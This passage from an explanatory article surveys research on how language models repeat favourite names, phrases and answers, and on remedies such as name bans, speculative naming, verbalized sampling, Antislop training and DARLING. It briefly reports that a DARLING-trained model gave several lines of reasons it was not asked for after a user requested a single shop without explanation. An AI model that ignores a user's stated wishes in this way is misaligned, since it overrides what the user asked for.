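| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The answer |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The method |
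| Factual background | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The perspective, within the facts |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Elements such as plot, tone and genre |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

To check this scheme, the researchers had 22 people judge whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. Only half of the people saw the scheme's definition for each kind of request, but the two groups' majority judgments correlated at 0.90. Language models that used the definitions also agreed closely with the people who hadn't seen them (0.90 to 0.94), while a comparison of vectors agreed less well (0.78). The models' advantage mostly disappeared for creative writing, where the vectors scored 0.79 and the three models scored between 0.67 and 0.87.

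Asking a model for variety in general terms can lead to wrong answers. When Jain and colleagues asked models for "different" or "diverse" answers to questions with one correct answer, the models gave two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. The researchers then had the models identify the kind of request before answering, and added an instruction about what should vary. With these changes, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet gave a single answer to factual questions and found two or three methods for mathematics problems.

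This approach depends on the model correctly identifying the kind of request. Commercial models did so about 85% of the time, and smaller open-weight models only about half the time. The test also favoured the method somewhat, because the models were instructed to vary the same features that the judges counted.

### What happens when developers ban a favourite

The obvious way to stop a model from overusing the name Elias is to tell it not to use the name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared this and six other remedies with ordinary output, using 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. In the main tests, each story had to include five things, which were given to the model as pictures or in a list.

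A general instruction to avoid clichéd names did not help. Collisions, in which two characters drawn at random have the same name, became slightly more common, though this could be chance. Banning each model's 20 most frequent names had a much larger effect. These are the average collision probabilities for 19 of the models:

| Method | Old favourites | New names | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
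| Ordinary stories | 0.0703 | 0.002 | 1× |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.0021 | 0.0142 | 1.34× |
| Reviewer that requests changes | 0.0017 | 0.0082 | 2.76× |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0.0000 | 0.0036 | 3.30× |

The ban removed 97% of the collisions on the old favourite names but made collisions on other names about seven times as common. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, could no longer use its favourite, Tiber, and called 44 characters Hemlock in about 200 stories. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but after it received a list of forbidden names, it called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

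This is displacement, which seems to have happened with Claude's fonts too. The ban also led models to invent more names. In English, the share of characters whose first name appears in US Social Security records fell from 52.2% to 20.2%.

Banning names reduces repetition, though it is a poor way to get natural ones. On average, the total collision probability fell from about 0.072 to 0.016, so the replacement names cancelled less than a fifth of the improvement. The new names concentrate just as heavily as the old ones in only some models, although the researchers write as if this were true of all of them.

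### Choosing names with a running count

Mozo Quesada and colleagues' own method, speculative naming, replaces the fixed list with a count that changes as the model writes more stories:

1. The model writes a story with numbered placeholders instead of names.
2. It proposes five sets of names for the characters and states a probability for each set.
3. A program gives each name a score, which is either its frequency in the model's ordinary stories or its frequency in the current run, whichever is higher. The count for the current run takes effect after 50 named characters.
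4. The program adds up the scores in each set and draws one set at random, with a lower chance for sets that contain overused names.
5. It puts the chosen names into the story and updates the count.

The chance of drawing set i is:

P(i) = pᵢ × exp(−λsᵢ) / Σ pⱼ × exp(−λsⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model stated for a set, sᵢ is the set's total score, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are only two sets. One contains Elara and has a stated probability of 60% and a score of 0.20. The other has a stated probability of 40% and a score of 0.01. If λ is 10, the program chooses the set with Elara only 18% of the time.

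A strict version discards any set that contains a name with a score of 0.02 or more, then takes the remaining set with the highest stated probability. If no sets remain, it takes the one with the lowest total score. This version reduced the collision probability by 95%, from 0.073 to 0.004.

Most of that improvement doesn't depend on the count. With λ at 0, which turns the penalty off, the collision probability still fell by 89%, to 0.008. Even a simpler method, in which the model used placeholders and then chose one set of names, achieved about three fifths of the possible reduction. The count mainly helps with names that the model keeps choosing. Elara remained the most common name throughout one Qwen model's run of 209 stories without the count, at 9% to 12% of characters, but Kaelen soon replaced it when the count was used, at 4% to 6%.

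The name Kaelen also shows a weakness in the 95% figure, which compares full names. Speculative naming produced far more two-part names, such as Kaelen Voss, than ordinary writing did. When the researchers compared only first names, the strict version's collision probability was 0.0100, hardly better than the 0.0108 for the reviewer, a separate step that checks names against a database and requests a change if a name is too common. The reviewer used fewer tokens on average, but the number per story was unpredictable, ranging from 470 to 16,885.

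It is also unclear whether readers notice the benefit. Three people, including the study's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. In 12 comparisons between the strict version and ordinary stories, the majority found the strict version's names more natural in six and the ordinary names in two, with four ties. Chance could easily produce that result (p = 0.29). The majority judged the ordinary story more creative in seven of the ten comparisons that had a winner.

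Changing the names in stories doesn't make their plots more varied. When the models no longer had to include five given things, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and changing the names did not prevent this.

### Asking for several answers at once

The step where the model proposes several sets with probabilities comes from verbalized sampling, a prompting method that works for any kind of text. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, designed the method to avoid mode collapse without retraining the model. The user asks for five responses with a probability for each, and can request only unusual ones, with probabilities below 0.10. A person or program can then choose among them.

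The reasoning is that a model tends to give the most typical reply to whatever it is asked. If asked to "Tell me a joke about coffee", it gives one very familiar joke, but if asked for a range of jokes, it gives a range because that is the typical reply to such a request. When the researchers asked for the name of a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with a probability for each, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. The model writes these figures as text rather than reading them from its internal probabilities. They also reproduce the imbalances of the web, where some states come up much more often than others.

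One prompt was to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With ordinary prompting, all three stories began with a woman called Elara vanishing from her partner's life. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapsed at a dance.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, measured by distances between vectors. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

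| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also casts doubt on the need for probabilities. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities, against 87.2% for a version with probabilities. For a small Llama model, the probabilities helped slightly.

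Zhang and colleagues also show that much of the variety survives training. On their scale of variety in poems, the base version of Tülu 3 70B scored 45.4%. After preference training, the model scored 10.8% when asked for one poem at a time but about 30% with verbalized sampling, so the training had reduced the variety of its default output more than the variety it could produce.

The method has drawbacks. The model writes five answers when the user may want one, and the standard prompt lowered quality, though less for larger models. For those models, versions of the prompt that had the model reason first, or asked for answers over several turns, avoided the loss. These quality ratings came from a language model. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

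An easier option is to raise the temperature (T), a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If a model continues a sentence with "lighthouse" 90% of the time and "bakery" 10%, a T of 1.5 changes this to 81% and 19%. But higher temperatures also make nonsensical tokens more likely, and Rios-Sialer notes that they add incoherence faster than novelty.

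*Intent Factored Generation* points out that methods that work on single tokens also often just paraphrase the same response. It proposes first sampling a few keywords or a summary with plenty of randomness, then writing the text from them. Randomness usually does less harm in the choice of subject than in the middle of a sentence, because a strange subject can still make a good story.

### Training a model to drop its favourite phrases

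Training changes the model once, so it doesn't have to be repeated for every request as prompting does. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that targets particular words and phrases. The first step is to compare a model's stories with human text to find which ones the model overuses. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, for example, the name Elara was about 85,500 times as common as in human writing.

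A program then lets the model write until one of the listed patterns appears, goes back to the pattern's first token, and collects plausible alternatives. If the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess Elara", the alternatives might include Nadia and Freya. For each alternative, training looks at a gap:

gap = model's score for the alternative − its score for the rejected token

The training widens the gap until it reaches a set margin, then stops. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens, to avoid damaging the rest of the model's writing.

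In Gemma 3 12B, this method reduced the listed patterns by 83% to 92%, depending on the length of the list. A language model's ratings of writing quality stayed within about one point of the original 67.8 out of 100. With the same examples, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, reduced the patterns by 81% to 82% and lowered the quality rating by 5 to 13 points. On Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers had to train more cautiously, and the new method reduced the patterns by only 66%.

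The program that runs a model can also block listed phrases as the model writes, without any training. This removed every listed pattern, but going back to rewrite them cut the writing speed by 69% to 96% with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns.

Removing thousands of patterns left the variety of the model's vocabulary at 95% to 101% of its original level. The suppression figures also count only listed patterns, so they don't measure whether other patterns replaced them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested a larger Gemma model with this training and found a collision probability of 0.044, about half the ordinary model's 0.091. Tiber was still the most common name. When they also banned the model's 20 most common names, it named 51 characters Fitzwilliam.

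Paech and colleagues warn that an automatic list could suppress a legitimate dialect or minority style, and recommend that people check the list. A phrase can be rare in the comparison text just because few of the writers included there use it.

### Rewarding answers that differ

Two other methods reward variety directly instead of listing what to avoid. Ordinary preference training teaches a model to prefer the best of several answers to the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead teaches it to prefer the most unusual of the high-quality answers to the most common of the low-quality ones.

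In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. On average, 24.1% of the original model's valid answers were distinct. The share fell to 8.5% after DPO with fresh answers at every step, but rose to 54.1% with the new method, at about the same quality. The paper describes its method as 45.6% more diverse, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the share was actually more than six times as high as with DPO.

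The paper's other main result, a 74.6% increase in the variety of stories, is less impressive than it sounds. The models only listed five keywords for a story with a given title, and they scored 6.4% lower on quality than models trained with DPO. When an unmodified Llama turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the advantage over DPO in distinct words shrank to 15%. The advantage over stories based on the original model's keywords was only 6%.

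Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, present a method called DARLING, which builds variety into the reward signal. The model writes several answers to a request, and a classifier decides which ones mean the same thing. The reward for each answer is:

reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ from it

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its quality score is multiplied by 2/3. If its quality is 0.8, its reward is 0.53. A joke that differs from all three others keeps its full score, so it would beat the puns with a quality of 0.6 but lose with 0.3. Multiplying the scores this way keeps a bad joke from winning just because it is different.

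The table compares the original models with versions trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) and by DARLING. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that uses GPT-4o to compare answers and corrects for their length.

| Model and training | Distinct answers per request | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
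| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

This is good evidence that outputs can be more varied without being worse. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that tries more kinds of answer during training finds better ones. But language models judged the answers, so human readers might rank them differently.

DARLING training can also make the model give explanations the user didn't want. In one example, a user asks for a single shop to buy a leather wallet from and doesn't want to hear the model's whole thought process. The original Llama answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but adds several lines of reasons each time.

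DARLING defines difference the same way for every request. This is safe in mathematics, because a wrong answer has a quality score of zero and receives no reward, however unusual it is. Factual questions with no automatic check don't have this safeguard. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with judges that consider the type of request. This increased the relevant kind of variety and allowed the training to discourage variety where only one answer is correct.

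### Giving different users different defaults

All these methods make one model's outputs more varied, but homogenization depends on what different people receive and keep. If everyone who asks for five baby names gets the same five, each parent sees a choice, but names across the population remain concentrated. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly criticizes some methods for offering the same type of creativity to every user who asks similar questions. The studies above measured samples from models, not what large groups of users went on to write or choose, so the case for population-level measures rests mostly on reasoning.

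A developer could give different conversations different defaults. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes one method that puts a random string in the prompt as a source of randomness, and another that trains a model to answer differently depending on a marker for one of several modes. Software could assign a mode at random at the start of each conversation. If there are M equally common modes, and no name occurs in more than one of them, two users' characters can share a name only if both users have the same mode:

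collision probability = average collision probability within a mode / M

If each of 20 modes were as repetitive as the ordinary models (0.073), overall repetition would be about 0.004. That matches the strict version of speculative naming without tripling the number of tokens. Real modes would share some names, so the actual gain would be smaller.

When several options are equally good, a model could list them and let an ordinary random number generator choose one. Models are bad at choosing randomly themselves. In the slides for *SimpleStrat*, a model asked to play rock paper scissors chooses rock 99 times out of 100. A coding agent could also use a generator to pick its random seed, and save the seed so other people can repeat the results.

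A random choice is just as arbitrary as a model's favourite, and a user who gets a random name has no reason to like it more than Elias. But when arbitrary choices differ between people, they tend not to add up to a common pattern. This justifies random choice for names, gifts or colour schemes, but not when one option is clearly better. A shop owner who asks for the most suitable payment service should get it, even if many other shops use it too.

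Shomik Jain, Kathleen Creel and Ashia Wilson argued in 2024 that decisions about scarce resources should be randomized if they rely on machine learning. If each firm held a lottery between two applicants whose scores were too close to separate, one small error would not exclude the same person everywhere. Random moral advice would be much harder to defend, because someone deciding whether to report an employer is better served by a reply that explains both sides than by one side picked at random.

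### Personalities, personalization and safety tests

Users can also make outputs more varied by choosing a personality for their chatbot. This adds little variety overall if few people do it, and it can backfire. The reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, for example, helped spread mentions of goblins to users who hadn't chosen it.

More personalities also require more testing. If a harmful behaviour occurs in one answer per thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Testing 20 personalities separately would take about 60,000 answers. Testing them all together would need fewer answers but could miss a problem confined to one personality, because one answer per thousand from that personality is only one per 20,000 overall.

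A safety team may also object to variety, because some of a model's uniformity is deliberate. A sensible compromise would be to keep facts and refusals the same in every mode and vary only matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not reduce safety or factual accuracy in their tests, which suggests that such a compromise is possible. But training for variety in stories could spread to other answers, as the goblins did, so developers would need to check that refusals haven't changed.

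Personalization goes further by adapting the model to each user. This preserved more variety in simulations by Thejaswi and colleagues, but people may receive their own opinions back and have less in common with everyone else. Rios-Sialer notes that recommendation algorithms can standardize what people discuss while fostering echo chambers. A population could therefore become more varied overall even as each group within it became more uniform.

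Random defaults avoid some of this problem because they don't sort people by their beliefs. If the defaults are redrawn for each conversation, nobody is confined to one version of the model either. A developer could combine the two approaches by having the model adapt to the user's writing style and choose randomly on small matters where the user hasn't expressed a view.

### Several suppliers, and someone to count

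Using models from several companies should help most with names and phrases. Paech and colleagues found that models from the same family overuse similar patterns, and that these patterns differ between families. In the ordinary stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, Gemma used the name Tiber most often, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used Elias. But Elara was among the top three names for many of the models. Using different companies' models also added little variety in Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests.

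*No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router, a program that learns which model to use for each request. A router could make one company's output more varied, but many companies using the same router might still send similar requests to the same model.

Someone also has to notice when a new favourite appears. The running count in speculative naming tracks favourites for one set of stories, and a supplier could do the same for all its users. The supplier would need to keep only totals for things such as names, libraries and fonts, not the conversations.

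A limit is harder to set at that scale. The strict version of speculative naming rejects names that reach 2% of characters, but a name just below the limit would still appear almost 20 million times among a billion characters. A limit of zero would be unnatural too, because human authors also reuse common names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues do not specify the right target. For names, a supplier could use birth records or published fiction as a guide. For advice, it could use the same kind of count to find out whether a model answers "no" too often, but using the count to balance political opinions would give the supplier considerable influence over what people hear.

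### Who would pay for variety

Speculative naming used about 2,650 tokens per story instead of 800. A novelist might gladly pay for the extra tokens, because distinctive names improve her own book. A programmer has less reason to choose an unusual software library. If that choice reduces the risk that thousands of programs fail at once, most of the benefit goes to other people, while the programmer has to deal with any problems the library causes. The two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring example faced a similar conflict.

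Training methods partly avoid this problem because the developer pays for the training once, and answers need not cost the user more afterward. If DARLING's results hold for current models, developers may even want to use such methods to improve quality.

Developers may get little credit for making outputs more varied. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that a model can do well on common tests while giving the same good answer every time. Adding a measure of variety to those tests would give developers a reason to compete on it. Large customers could also ask for such a measure when they choose a supplier. Each pupil sees only one essay, but a school system that buys a chatbot for 100,000 pupils will see if their essays start to sound alike.
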